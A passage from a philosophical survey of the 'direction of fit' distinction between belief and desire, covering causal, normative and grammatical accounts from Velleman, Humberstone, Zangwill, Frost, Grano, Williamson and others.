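Velleman would not regard every case of this kind as a counterexample. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argued that intentions are self-fulfilling expectations. On this view, a diner may say whatever she likes about what she will have for lunch, because she will have whatever she says. A 1992 review of *Practical Reflection* in the *Philosophical Review* objects that such an expectation is not true, because a belief can be true only if it conforms to a reality that is there before it. Self-fulfilling beliefs would then not be true beliefs, so they would not threaten the claim that the facts cause true beliefs. But the objection is hard to accept, because an insomniac who expected to be awake at four in the morning, and is, was right even if the expectation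 itself kept him awake.

The lecture notes also give an example from the philosopher Rae Langton, in which a box contains a card of whatever colour a person believes it to have. Langton doubts that anyone could form a belief about the card's colour on this basis, and she suggests that doing so would give belief the wrong direction of fit. But suppose someone comes to believe that the card is red, and this turns it red. He has not chosen a red card and may not want one. If the box malfunctioned and the card came out blue, he would have been mistaken, as the insomniac would be if he dropped off at midnight. His state therefore has the direction of fit of a belief, even though the causation runs from mind to world.

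More cautiously, Velleman claims that mental mechanisms that track the truth regulate our beliefs. These include perception and others that can deal with the future and with numbers. This version handles the hard cases better, but Frost points out that it loses the symmetry between belief and choice, because it relates belief to a range of regulating mechanisms but choice to the thing chosen. Relating choice to regulating mechanisms as well would not restore the symmetry. A mechanism that makes a thought true by producing what the thought is about could count as another way of tracking the truth, and choice would then look like a special case of belief.

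### Kissine's causal conditions and the case for giving up

Kissine accepts that causation matters, but makes it part of what it takes for a state to be satisfied. He had argued against Searle that describing how rational people react to a disappointed belief or desire does not explain how beliefs differ from desires. His more general conclusion, which also applies to Smith's test, is that no definition in terms of what would happen can separate the kinds of state until we have settled whether the state in question is satisfied. The farmer who expects rain and the farmer who wants it will react differently when the day turns out dry, but Kissine wants to know what distinguishes them the evening before.

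Smith can fairly reply that dispositions exist before anything triggers them, and that the farmers already differ in what they would do if they heard a forecast of sunshine. The farmer who expects rain would tend to stop expecting it, but only if he trusted the forecast, so this reply leads back to Sobel and Copp's dilemma.

Kissine's own account uses actual causal relations. Suppose a woman sees a man approaching through fog and believes that he is wearing a red cap. Her belief is satisfied only if the man fits the description under which she thinks of him and her perceptual contact with him causes the belief. Intentions have two corresponding conditions. If Kissine intends to drink a beer, what happens must fit that description, and it must come about through a chain of control from his intention to his movements. Drinking melted butter by mistake fails only the first condition, while being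 made to drink the beer by someone using ropes and pulleys fails only the second. Because these are conditions for satisfaction, they also apply to beliefs and intentions that are not satisfied, unlike Velleman's contrast.

For Kissine, intention is the mirror image of this kind of belief, but desire is not, because a desire has no causal condition. Someone who wants a glass of water gets what he wants when he gets the water, wherever it came from. Kissine also uses this point to explain why people can have conflicting desires without being irrational. Oedipus can want to marry Jocasta because she is beautiful and want not to because she snores, since neither desire is required to bring about its own satisfaction. Kissine therefore has to distinguish desires from beliefs by the absence of a causal condition. That may be a real difference, but lacking a causal condition is not the same as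 having the opposite direction of fit, which was the metaphor's explanation of how desire differs from belief.

Milliken (2008), in *In a Fitter Direction*, reviews the attempts to explain the metaphor and concludes that philosophers should abandon it. He argues that it ignores the complexity of what beliefs and desires do, and leads people to look for a single, fundamental contrast that they are unlikely to find. The descriptive accounts largely support him. Smith's single contrast gave way to packages of dispositions, and Velleman's to a variety of mechanisms. But the case for dropping the phrase altogether is weaker, because it may still be a convenient label for the two packages, as Smith intended, as long as no argument depends on the word "direction".

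Milliken's conclusion would also be premature if a normative account could succeed where the descriptive ones fail. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) takes this view. It concedes that Smith's introduced state looks and works like a belief, so his account is viciously circular, but recommends that Humeans keep the metaphor and explain it in terms of norms. Sobel and Copp had already argued that normative accounts fail too, partly because they face the same problem with the introduced state. According to the 2010 paper, a normative account can survive their criticism, but Humeans may not want it, because Kantians, who hold that reason can move people to act without a prior desire, could accept it too. Humeans could then no longer use direction of fit as an argument against Kantians.

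## Can the difference be defined by what ought to change?

Normative accounts start from the slogan that people should give up false beliefs, while the world should change to fit their desires. These accounts have an advantage over Smith's test because Fred's stubborn belief that it won't rain can still count as a belief. He ought to give it up if it is false, even if he tends to keep it.

The slogan is harder to accept for desire. A man might have a passing desire to murder someone out of curiosity. Frost says that there is no moral sense in which the world should fit this desire, not even one that other considerations outweigh. If "should" means that the man has a reason to act, the slogan seems to imply that he acquires a decisive reason to kill merely by wanting to. Even a committed subjectivist, who thinks that reasons for action come from desires, would want to qualify that implication.

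Belief also restricts what "should" can mean. A patient may recover faster because she wrongly thinks that her illness is mild, and her mistaken belief may be good for everyone around her too. Lloyd Humberstone argued that a belief's being mistaken therefore can't consist in its being bad to have. Frost adds that an appeal to natural selection fails for the same reason, since a false belief can also help a creature survive. A normative account needs a kind of "should" that counts against the patient's useful belief without implying that a murder should happen.

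### Humberstone's conditional intentions

In "Direction of Fit" (1992), Humberstone looks for this "should" in the person's own intentions. He argues that part of believing something is intending not to believe it if it is false, and that part of wanting something is intending that it be so, given that one wants it. These intentions are higher-order, meaning that they concern another of the person's attitudes. In his notation, B stands for "believes that", W for "wants that" (or has some other favourable attitude), ¬ for "not", and the slash for "given that".

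| | Belief that p | Desire that p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | Intend(¬Bp / ¬p) | Intend(p / Wp) |
| In words | one intends not to believe p, given that p is false | one intends that p be true, given that one wants it |
| What the person treats as fixed | the world | the desire |
| What the person intends to adjust | the belief | the world |

The slash is essential. Suppose Ana intended only not to have the false belief that the window is open. She could do that by going upstairs and opening the window. The formula rules this out by treating the closed window as given, which leaves only her belief to change. Ben could likewise avoid an unsatisfied desire by ceasing to want the window open, but his formula treats the desire as given. Both formulas are about avoiding a mismatch, but they differ in which side the person holds fixed. This difference comes closer to a pair of opposite directions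 than anything in Smith's account.

The formulas also handle the case of the patient, who has failed by her own standard, however much good the failure does her. And nobody has to claim that a murder ought to happen, since the only requirement that the world change would come from the man's own intention. But he has no such intention, because he finds the desire repellent and would never act on it. Humberstone's formula therefore implies that he doesn't have the desire at all.

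Humberstone accepts that people can be alienated from their desires in this way. He replies that "intend" was the wrong word because it implies too much commitment, but he doesn't offer a better one. Frost calls the missing attitude a "humberstention" and finds it very unclear what it could be. It can't be wanting or valuing, since Humberstone rejects both for the belief formula. (The patient might want to go on believing that her illness is mild even if it isn't.) The attitude would have to be firmer than a wish but less committed than an intention, and no familiar attitude is both.

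Humberstone's account also has difficulty with animals and infants. If a dog believes that its ball is under the sofa, the account seems to require the dog to have an intention about its own belief, and so some conception of belief. A defender could say that the intention is implicit in the dog's behaviour, because the dog stops searching there once it has looked and found nothing. But then "intention" only names a belief's tendency to disappear when perception contradicts it, and the account is the same as Smith's.

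Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone faces a problem similar to a standard objection to Smith. Smith makes belief depend on a disposition and Humberstone makes it depend on an intention, and a believer might lack either. Fred could be so proud of his faith in the weather that he intends to keep believing it won't rain, whatever happens. That would be unreasonable, but he would still believe it.

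The account is also circular. Both formulas begin with "Intend", and intention is itself a state with a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the formulas can't explain that direction to anyone who doesn't already understand it. Humberstone acknowledges the circularity and defends it against one version of the objection. The account also threatens a regress, because his formula for desire covers other favourable attitudes, including intentions, so each higher-order intention would seem to require another above it. He could reply that anyone who intends something thereby intends the intention to succeed, without needing a separate attitude. That is plausible, but then intention has its direction of fit independently of the formula.

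Frost considers replacing "Intend" with "Standard". A belief would then come with the standard that one not hold it if it is false, whatever the believer intends. This handles the cases of Fred, the dog and the man who disowns his desire. But Humberstone had complained that Anscombe left the source of the norm mysterious, and the revised formula does too.

### Standards from rationality and reasons

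Nick Zangwill derives the standard from rationality. In "Direction of Fit and Normative Functionalism" (1998), he keeps the functionalist idea that a state's relations to other states make it the kind of state it is. But the relations that interest him concern what makes what rational, rather than what causes what. Sobel and Copp report his definitions. A state with the content p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would rationalize it, and it is a desire only if it would by itself rationalize the intention to bring p about. ("Rationalize" here means "make reasonable", with no suggestion of a flimsy excuse.)

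Ana's belief that the window is open is the kind of state that seeing an open window would rationally support, while Ben's desire is the kind that rationally supports an intention to open it. There is a sort of direction here, since the belief receives support and the desire gives it. The definition of belief works less well for the belief that 17 is prime, because it is hard to say what a perceptual experience with that content would be.

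Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, calls these norms "horizontal" because they hold between attitudes. He doesn't rely on "vertical" relations, such as truth and satisfaction, which hold between an attitude and the world. He adds that the norms can apply to people who have no disposition to obey them, and that other considerations can outweigh them. If someone seems to see a dagger, the experience gives him some reason to believe there is one in front of him, even if he knows he is hallucinating and should not believe it on balance.

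On this view, the desire to murder gives some rational, though not moral, support to the intention to murder, but other considerations outweigh it. The plan to kill would at least make more sense in someone who had the desire than in someone who didn't. This may be all that Zangwill needs, though it may seem too generous to say that idle curiosity makes the plan even slightly more reasonable.

Gregory's own account defines desire directly in terms of reasons. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the definition, which Gregory calls "unashamedly normative". A mental state that P is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives the person a subjective reason to make P the case. A subjective reason depends on the person's own point of view. Someone who thinks her house is on fire has a subjective reason to run outside, even if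 there is no fire.

A subjective reason can therefore be a very bad guide to what there is good reason to do, which makes it easier to say that the man has one for murder. Gregory's later paper *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something is believing that there is reason to do it. The man would then have a false belief about reasons, and this might give him a subjective reason, because what is rational for someone depends partly on what he believes, even when he is wrong.

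Some desires are impossible to act on. A woman may want yesterday's picnic to have been dry, and on Gregory's definition this gives her a reason to make it dry. He could reply that her state is a wish rather than a desire, or that she has the reason but can't act on it. The first reply narrows what counts as a desire, and the second requires that someone can have a reason to do the impossible.

Paar thinks the definition is useful for fitting-attitude theories of value, which hold that a thing is good if it is fitting to have a certain attitude, often desire, towards it. Paar concludes that a normative account of direction of fit particularly suits the fitting-attitude theories that explain value in terms of reasons, because it explains desire in terms of reasons too.

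*A State of Besire* (2021) describes Sergio Tenenbaum's version, which gives the simplest verdict on the murder. He holds that evidence ought to guide theoretical reasoning and a vision of the good ought to guide practical reasoning. A belief is defective if it does not respond properly to evidence, and a desire is defective if it does not guide the person to the good. On this view, the desire to murder is defective, and there is no need to find a sense in which the world should fit it. But this changes the original idea considerably, because desires now have to meet a standard, as beliefs do, and a mismatch with how things are is no longer what makes a desire defective.

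### Truth and satisfaction

Sobel and Copp object to any account that defines belief and desire by a norm relating them to the world. Such an account might say that a person ought to believe p only if p is true, but can properly desire p even if p is false. They think any account of this kind presupposes that beliefs can be true and that desires can only be satisfied. The difference between truth and satisfaction is part of what direction of fit was supposed to explain, as Zangwill himself had remarked.

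But the same open window would make Ana's belief true and satisfy Ben's desire, so truth and satisfaction may hardly differ. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) quote Dennis Stampe's description of the satisfaction of desire as "truth by a different name", and say this view is widely shared. On this view, we only need to explain why we use two names.

A normativist can use this against Sobel and Copp. Her definition need only mention whether the proposition p is true, and p can be the content of either state. It need not mention the truth of beliefs or the satisfaction of desires. When p is false, the person ought to give up one kind of state but not the other. We then say "true" when the first kind matches the world and "satisfied" when the second kind does. The norm explains why there are two words, so the definition is not circular on this point.

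Accounts like Zangwill's, which relate beliefs and desires to other states of mind, face the second half of the objection. Zangwill has to specify a perceptual experience that is not a belief but counts against other beliefs exactly as a contrary belief would. Sobel and Copp doubt that such a state exists, for the reasons they gave against Smith.

The objection has less force here than it had against Smith. The experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road has no visible tendency to believe the road is wet. But a reason for belief can exist without having any effect, so Zangwill can say that the appearance gives her some reason, which her knowledge of hot roads outweighs. An opponent might answer that an appearance she knows to be misleading gives her no reason at all. Zangwill would then have to say that only undefeated experiences support beliefs, and explain "undefeated"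 without mentioning what she already believes.

### Which comes first, the state or the norm?

Sobel and Copp have a more basic objection, which applies to every normative account. They think a state has its norms because it is a belief or a desire, not the other way round. They compare this to murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts that distinguish it from other killings. Similarly, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between them must explain why. Perhaps to believe something is to take it to be true, and the norm follows from that.

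Zangwill now agrees with part of this. He distinguishes two versions of what he calls normative essentialism. On the strong version, which he held in 1998, to have an attitude is to be subject to certain rational norms. On the weak version, which he adopted in 2005, an attitude has its own nature, which explains why the norms apply. The norms are still essential, because nothing could have that nature without being subject to them. He prefers the weak version because we ordinarily think that what people believe and want explains why they are subject to rational requirements.

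This answers Sobel and Copp, but it doesn't explain what belief and desire are. On the weak version, norms might pick out beliefs and desires the way an angle sum of 180 degrees picks out triangles among flat figures with straight sides. Only triangles have that sum, but having three sides is what makes them triangles. Zangwill says that the nature of the attitudes is itself non-normative, so we still need a non-normative account of it. The natural place to look is the kind of causal role that Smith was trying to describe.

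Zangwill also has to accept that we can sometimes deduce what someone rationally ought to do from plain facts about her mind. If she is angry with a colleague but doesn't believe he has done anything wrong, it follows that she is being irrational. This conflicts with a principle usually credited to Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He keeps the principle for morality but rejects it for rationality.

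A defender of the strong version could compare a belief to a debt. When a person owes five pounds because she borrowed it, we can describe the borrowing without mentioning obligations, but the debt itself is just her obligation to repay. Likewise, facts about a person's brain and behaviour might explain why certain norms apply to her, and her belief might consist in those norms applying. Sobel and Copp would then be right that there is an underlying non-normative difference, but wrong to assume that it is the difference between belief and desire.

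Zangwill discusses another objection to the strong version. When we call an act wrong, we must be ready to point to something about it that makes it wrong. If calling a state a belief were also a normative judgement, we would need similar support for it, and we don't seem to. But McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, define normativism as a claim about the essence of belief, which doesn't imply that norms are part of the concept. People talked about water for centuries without knowing it was H2O, and they might similarly talk about beliefs without making normative judgements. So the strong version remains possible, although it still conflicts with the ordinary thought that led Zangwill to abandon it.

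### One relation in two directions

Frost argues that the trouble lies in the idea of direction of fit itself, which requires a single relation taken in two orders. We can write the norm for belief as Ought-to-Fit(mind, world) and the norm for desire as Ought-to-Fit(world, mind). If a theory qualifies only one of these norms, the two no longer share a relation. Frost's requirement also excludes a theory that explains belief in normative terms and desire in causal terms. *A State of Besire* notes that such a theory is possible, but that its asymmetry may seem a problem for all talk of directions of fit.

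Frost then raises three problems. The first is which kind of norm the definition should use. Moral norms and norms about what is useful have already failed for one state or the other. Reasons look more promising, but reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, and theoretical rationality differs from practical rationality. A theory that uses either distinction assumes the difference between theoretical and practical thought, which direction of fit was supposed to explain. This is a serious objection to using Gregory's or Zangwill's account to explain that difference. It is less serious if we only want to tell beliefs from desires, since we may already know how a reason to believe something differs from a reason to do something.

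The remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, by which a belief would be correct if and only if it matched the world, and some part of the world would be correct if and only if it matched the desire. Gideon Rosen questions whether correctness is a norm. There is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to play it that way, and a pianist may have good reason to play wrong notes for a laugh. Frost replies that correctness is a limiting case of a norm. A false belief is incorrect in itself, whereas a false sentence is not, and a mere description would not capture this difference.

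Even the standard for belief is disputed. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that valid prescriptions about what to believe always come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. If he is right, Ana's false belief that the window is open need not violate any special norm of belief. A normativist could accept this and still call the belief incorrect, using a weaker notion than "ought". But that notion is even harder to apply to a desire, since it would be very strange to call a living person incorrect because somebody wants him dead.

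The second problem is that every belief is subject to the standard of truth, even a belief about something that doesn't exist, but not every intention is subject to a corresponding standard. Anscombe's example of a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford shows this. No shop there sells any, so he never even starts to buy it, and there is no purchase to fall short of what he intended. Frost compares him to a person who sets off for the edge of the world and isn't really walking to it, whatever she thinks.

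One possible reply is that the world as a whole falls short, because the man has no shark tackle in it. Frost thinks that locating the fault this way would require negative states of affairs, such as his not having the tackle, which no defender of direction of fit means to accept. This seems too strict. The slogan was always about the world, and we can say that the world doesn't match his intention without listing the negative facts in it. But the reply leaves a difficulty about "ought". Nobody could have made the man's shopping trip succeed, so it is unclear who or what failed to do as it should.

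The theorist could instead say that only intentions behind an actual attempt have the world-to-mind direction. The standard would then always have a performance to apply to. But this would pair beliefs with performances, as Frost thinks Anscombe did, and he doesn't regard that as a theory of direction of fit.

Frost's third problem is that the two kinds of state differ in form. People believe *that* something is so, but they intend *to do* something, and an action is not a proposition. The theorist can rephrase the shopper's intention as an intention that he buy butter. But intentions still seem to concern what the person himself will do, while beliefs can be about anything. If the theorist allows states with the world-to-mind direction to be about anything too, someone could have such a state with the content that 2 + 2 = 4, and the direction would no longer have any essential connection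 with action.

This works better against intention than against desire. Ben can want it to rain, or want his sister to win a race, so desires range almost as widely as beliefs. Desires can also be closely connected with action without being about it. If Ben wants his sister to win, he may intend to lend her his running shoes. This is a reply to Frost, who thinks a theory that gives up the essential link with action has lost its point.

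Frost traces all three problems to the idea that the world is under an obligation. Suppose someone has put on weight and says that last year's jeans ought to fit him. The remark is petulant, because jeans can't recognise that they are too small and change their size. If "ought" implies "can", any demand must fall on someone who is able to meet it. A false belief can't correct itself either, but the believer can give it up. So the demand to change a belief and the demand to change the world both fall on a person. When the standard concerns her actions, it is her actions that fall short, and they are not a part of the world separate from her mind.

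A normativist can accept this and restate the slogan: given how the world is, a person ought to adjust her beliefs, and given what she wants, she ought to adjust the world. The order of adjustment is still reversed, much as in Humberstone's formulas. But the two "oughts" differ in strength. Ana is wrong if she goes on believing that the closed window is open, while Ben has at most a reason to open it, which the rain may outweigh. The man who wants to murder ought not to change the world to fit his desire.

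Miracchi and Carter reject the contrast for a different reason. They argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to norms in both directions, and they think it is ethically important not to see action as essentially bending the world to one's mind. A carpenter who finds a split in a plank should change her design, even though the design specifies what she should make.

### How much symmetry does the distinction need?

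Frost's requirement is a fair test for anyone who wants direction of fit to explain why there are exactly two kinds of thought. None of the normative accounts passes it. Humberstone comes closest, but only by appealing to an intention whose direction of fit he doesn't explain.

Other uses of the distinction need much less. Computer engineers distinguish input devices from output devices, although a touchscreen is both and a keyboard is not a printer in reverse. Keyboards and printers work and fail in different ways, but the distinction is still useful because it shows which way information travels. Similarly, we can say that Ana's belief is open to correction by the facts and that Ben's desire gives him a reason to change the facts, without claiming that one relation is the reverse of the other.

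If the two norms are only loosely related, we can't infer that a state is desire-like from the fact that it isn't belief-like, and we can't rule out states that are both. Such a pair of norms therefore can't protect the Humean theory of motivation.

The standard for belief is also much more secure than any standard for desire. Frost allows that it may make sense to define beliefs as the states that are correct if and only if they are true, but expects no equally strong standard for states like desire and intention. The standard for belief would be enough to separate Ana's state from Ben's, but it would also group assumptions with Ben's state. When a detective assumes for the sake of argument that the butler is innocent, she makes no mistake if he is guilty, and she need not want him to be innocent.

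## Do assuming, intending and knowing fit the scheme?

If direction of fit depends on whether the mind or the world should change when the two don't match, the detective's assumption that the butler is innocent has neither direction. But she uses it much more like a belief than a desire. She works out from it who else had a key to the study, just as she would if she believed it. Daydreams are similar. A woman on a bus who imagines that she is sailing to Brazil pictures the voyage as under way, but the fact that she is on a bus doesn't make her daydream faulty.

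One could say these states have an empty direction of fit, as an apology does in Searle's example. But David Velleman thinks they have the same direction of fit as belief, and that philosophers have confused direction of fit with something else.

### Regarding a proposition as true

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, explains his distinction between regarding a proposition as true and regarding it as *to be made true*. To regard it as true is to take it as a report of how things already are, while to regard it as to be made true is to take it as a pattern for the world to follow. He also calls the first regarding it as a *factum* (a thing done) and the second regarding it as a *faciendum* (a thing to be done). Ana regards the window's being open as a factum, and Ben regards it as a faciendum. The detective also regards the butler's innocence as a factum, but only while she is arguing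 from it.

When someone regards a proposition as true, "as true" describes how they take the proposition and adds nothing to the proposition itself. They don't need a further belief that it is true. If every belief that p contained a belief that p is true, that second belief would have to contain a third, and so on without end.

According to Velleman, the woman on the bus regards her voyage as true in imagination, even though she knows where she is. He counts this as a way of regarding it as true. She pictures the voyage as happening rather than as something to arrange. If she would also like to sail to Brazil, that is a second attitude to the same proposition.

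Belief involves something more, which Velleman calls its aim. He uses "accept" for what belief, assumption and fantasy have in common, and distinguishes them by what regulates the acceptance. The detective takes up her assumption because it may lead to a discovery, and drops it when it stops being useful. The daydreamer keeps hers for as long as she enjoys it. But Ana accepts that the window is open when the evidence points that way, and goes on accepting it until the evidence points the other way. A belief is an acceptance regulated in a way designed to track the truth. (The word "designed" leaves room for people like Fred, whose belief about the rain tracks the truth badly.)

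On this view, falsity is a failure in a belief because of belief's aim, not its direction of fit. Searle's "responsibility for fitting" conflates the two. When someone assumes something purely for the sake of argument, it doesn't matter whether the assumption fits the world, so neither the assumption nor the world has any responsibility to fit the other.

The desire-like states also differ in their aims. Wishing, hoping and desiring are all ways of regarding something as to be made true, but Velleman suggests that only desire aims at the attainable. People can wish for what seems impossible, but he thinks they can't desire it, or anything that already seems to have happened. He rejects the view that desire aims at what really ought to come about, though that would be the more obvious parallel with belief. He infers that, from the person's own point of view, wanting something no more justifies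 an action than imagining something justifies a belief. Gregory's definition, on which a desire gives the person a subjective reason to act, implies the opposite.

Velleman's account is right about the detective, but it leaves the central contrast largely unexplained. He explains in some detail how believing differs from assuming, but says much less about what the two share. "To be made true" is also a strange description of some wishes. A person who wishes she had never been born can hardly regard this as something to bring about.

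### What follows from a belief and from a desire

Archer looks for the shared feature in reasoning. His example uses modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Suppose someone says, "The office door is shut. If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away." It follows that Professor Smith is away. If the first sentence is "Shut the office door!" instead, nothing follows about Professor Smith, because a person can give that order while the door is wide open. Archer has granted that the remark and the order share a proposition, so the difference in what follows must come from the speaker asserting it in one case and commanding it in the other.

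The same holds for states of mind. Someone who believes that the door is shut can conclude that Professor Smith is away, but someone who merely wants it shut cannot. Archer calls the combination of a proposition and an attitude "psychological content" and thinks it comes in two kinds, indicative and imperative. Only the indicative kind is true or false and can feature in ordinary valid arguments. Direction of fit is the difference between the two kinds, and it implies nothing about when a person should give up the state.

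This puts assumptions with beliefs, since we often argue from assumptions. It also covers fantasies. Archer imagines going to a fan convention and pretending to be Harry Potter. Within the pretence, he can reason that he is Harry Potter, that if he is Harry Potter then Voldemort killed his parents, and therefore that Voldemort killed his parents. The argument is valid even though he believes neither that he is Harry Potter nor that Voldemort killed his parents.

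The order "Fight for freedom!" seems to follow from "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism!", because anyone who obeys those two orders will also obey the first. But an argument is classically valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and orders are not true or false. So Archer thinks inferences between orders are valid in a different sense, if they are valid at all.

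Velleman's claim that fantasies justify nothing, not even other fantasies, is compatible with the Harry Potter example, although the two seem to conflict. In the example, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument gives nobody a reason to believe it. Similarly, the detective can conclude that the gardener did it *if* the butler is innocent, but she can't arrest the gardener on the basis of an assumption.

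Grano reports a reviewer's objection that the Harry Potter argument shows nothing about pretending, because the word "pretend" doesn't appear in it. The three sentences form a valid argument no matter who says them or why. To draw a conclusion about attitudes, Archer has to add that a person who pretends that p can use p as a premise, while a person who wants p can't. This seems true, but the natural explanation is that the pretender regards p as true, at least in the pretence, and the person who wants p doesn't, which is Velleman's distinction again. Archer has found a good sign of whether someone regards a proposition as true, but probably not a deeper account of what regarding it as true is.

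Both philosophers also address a different question to some extent. Platts and Searle wanted to explain why a mismatch is a failing in a belief but not in a desire. An account that gives belief and daydreaming the same direction of fit can't explain this by direction alone. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective prompts several intuitions, which later philosophers treated as one.

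Tenenbaum thinks "direction of fit" is best used for the step from a provisional attitude to a settled one. We take this step when we settle whether to believe that a stick in water is bent, as it looks, or whether to eat a tempting second slice of cake. Theoretical and practical enquiry differ in the ideals that guide this step. But he doubts that anyone can state the difference without circularity, so the notion won't define belief and desire.

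He also thinks that it doesn't explain the shopping list. In his view, Anscombe's story contrasts two mistakes in inference. The shopper goes wrong in moving from the general word "butter" to a particular packet, and the detective goes wrong in reaching a general description. This brings the story close to Austin's original use of "direction of fit", for finding an item to suit a name or a name to suit an item. But the move from general to particular can't be the whole explanation. If someone asks a man which packet on a shelf is butter and he points to the margarine, he has also gone from a word to a thing, but his mistake is one of judgement.

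### The evidence from grammar

Grammar provides some independent evidence about where assumptions and fantasies belong. A Spanish speaker who believes that it is raining says "creo que llueve", with the verb in the indicative, but one who wants it to rain says "quiero que llueva", with the verb in the subjunctive. English makes a similar distinction between clauses with "that" and infinitives, which can begin with "for", as in "Pat would like very much for it to rain".

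The linguist Donka Farkas considered in 1992 whether direction of fit could explain the choice of mood in Romance languages. She rejected the idea, mainly because nobody had described the two directions precisely enough to apply them. Assumptions illustrate the problem. A person can keep an assumption that is false, which suggests that assumptions lack belief's direction of fit, but a person who assumes something temporarily treats it as true, which suggests that they have it.

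Grano asks whether Moltmann's test, which uses the word "correct", can meet this objection. The test gives a clear answer for assumptions, since calling an assumption correct means saying that its content is true. Grano adds a second test, which uses the phrase "good reason". "Ann has good reason to believe that she will be a doctor one day" means that she probably will be. "Ann has good reason to want to be a doctor one day" is odd, and if it means anything, it doesn't mean that she probably will be. The hypothesis is that verbs for belief-like states take indicative clauses with "that", and verbs for desire-like states take infinitives that can begin with "for".

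| Verb | Takes "that" and the indicative? | Takes "for … to"? | Does "correct" mean that the content is true? | Can "good reason to" mean that the content is likely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| believe, assume | yes | no | yes | yes |
| want, intend | no | yes | no | no |
| hope | yes | yes | no | yes, with "that" |
| fear | yes | no | no | yes |
| pretend, dream | yes | no | no | no |

The first two rows fit the hypothesis well. "Intend" is particularly useful because it is evidence against a rival theory. On that theory, "want" differs from "believe" because wanting involves ranking possibilities as well as having a view about which ones are open. "Hope" allows both constructions because hopes have to be realistic and consistent with one another, which lets a language treat the ranking and the view as one. But intentions have to be realistic and consistent too. It is odd to say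 that Pat intends or hopes to live forever, but not that he wants to. The theory therefore wrongly predicts that "intend" also allows both constructions.

"Hope" fails the "correct" test but passes the other test when followed by a "that" clause. Grano concludes that hope has both a belief-like and a desire-like side, and that the choice of clause affects which side is prominent. If Grano is right, the "correct" test misses some belief-like states.

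The verbs of fiction, such as "pretend" and "dream", are harder to explain. They have the same grammar as "believe" but fail both tests. Perhaps they have no direction of fit, and the hypothesis doesn't apply to them. Or perhaps they have belief's direction, as Archer and Velleman hold, and the tests are inadequate. Farkas grouped them with belief because they describe a world, even if it isn't the actual one. Grano also considers whether such verbs contain a hidden element of pretence, so that to pretend that p is to pretend to believe it. That works for "pretend", but someone can dream that she is falling without dreaming that she believes it.

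The grammar gives some support to Velleman's grouping. If direction of fit depended on which side should change, we would have no reason to expect "dream" to behave like "believe". But Farkas's objection still has force, because neither test predicts the grammar of "dream". The grammar may instead reflect something else, such as time. Most desire-like attitudes concern the future, since nobody can change the past, and the more flexible "hope" can also concern the past. Grano's possible counterexample to this explanation is "foresee", which concerns only the future but takes "that". He leaves open whether direction of fit or some other property explains the pattern.

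### Knowledge as the mirror of action

Intending is grammatically like wanting, but as Kissine pointed out, carrying out an intention takes more than a match between mind and world. If a gust of wind opens the window before Ben can, he has what he wanted but hasn't done what he intended. A belief can likewise match the world without being knowledge. If Ana guesses that the window is open and it happens to be, her belief is true, but she doesn't know that the window is open.

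Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, made this parallel the starting point of *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). He later explained in *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) that a belief is knowledge when it fits the world because all went well in the process that led to the belief. Similarly, an action is intentional when the world fits a desire because all goes well in the process that leads from the desire. So action stands to desire as knowledge stands to belief, with the direction of fit reversed. Williamson used the analogy to argue that knowledge should be as central to the study of belief as action is to the study of desire and intention.

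In 2017 Williamson replaced desire with intention. He explains that the original analogy made action closer to desire than to belief, whereas desire and belief are supposed to be equal partners in practical deliberation, both serving as inputs. The counterpart of belief should be an output, and it should be present whether or not things then go well. Intention meets both conditions. Trying is a weaker candidate, because a man can intend to run a marathon before he dies and never try. Desire, as an input, then moves to belief's side of the analogy, and Williamson suggests that desires consist in beliefs, perhaps about what would be good. In *Knowing and believing, acting and intending*, he says that when everything goes well, a person acts on what she knows.

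Knowledge fits the original definition of direction of fit awkwardly. Nobody can know that a window is open if it is closed, so knowledge always matches the world, and we never have to ask which of the two should change. Grano sets "regret" aside for a similar reason, since people can regret only what they take to be true. We could say that knowledge inherits its direction from belief, which can be false. But Williamson wants to explain belief through knowledge, so he has to start with the idea that the mind has adapted to the world rather than derive it from cases of mismatch.

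### Norms in both directions

Miracchi and Carter accept much of what Williamson says about knowledge, but reject his view that action is its mirror image, because they think action and knowledge are each subject to norms in both directions of fit. In one of their examples, a professor keeps pursuing a graduate student after she has repeatedly turned him down. The world doesn't fit his intention, but plainly he should give the intention up. In ballroom dancing, the follower has to fit her movements to the leader's, and the leader has to respond to what the follower can do. Here, sensitivity to the facts is part of what the dancers are trying to achieve rather than an extra ethical demand. Similarly, a person who aims to know something aims to bring about a state of the world in which she stands in the right relation to the facts.

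The professor is a weak example here. He ought to give up his intention even if it is about to succeed, so the fault isn't a mismatch. Miracchi and Carter also say that people should give up intentions they can't carry out, which is closer to what they need. But the facts that count against an intention are different from those that count against a belief. Ana should give up her belief that the window is open because it is closed. Ben can still intend to open it, and has to give up that intention only if he can't open it.

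The dancer is a better example, but a defender of direction of fit can accommodate her too. She intends to move with the leader. If she steps the wrong way, the mistake is in her step, and she can't correct it by intending something else. Anscombe calls this a mistake in performance. The dancer has to attend constantly to the leader to avoid it, but her intention still has the usual world-to-mind direction.

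The argument about knowledge depends on what a belief is. When Ana goes upstairs to find out about the window, her intention to find out has a world-to-mind direction, while her resulting belief seems to have only a mind-to-world direction. Miracchi and Carter would not separate the two so sharply, because they regard the belief itself as an attempt to know. If that is right, a false belief is a failed attempt, like coming home with margarine. But it is not obvious that believing something is always an attempt, even in their loose sense of the word.

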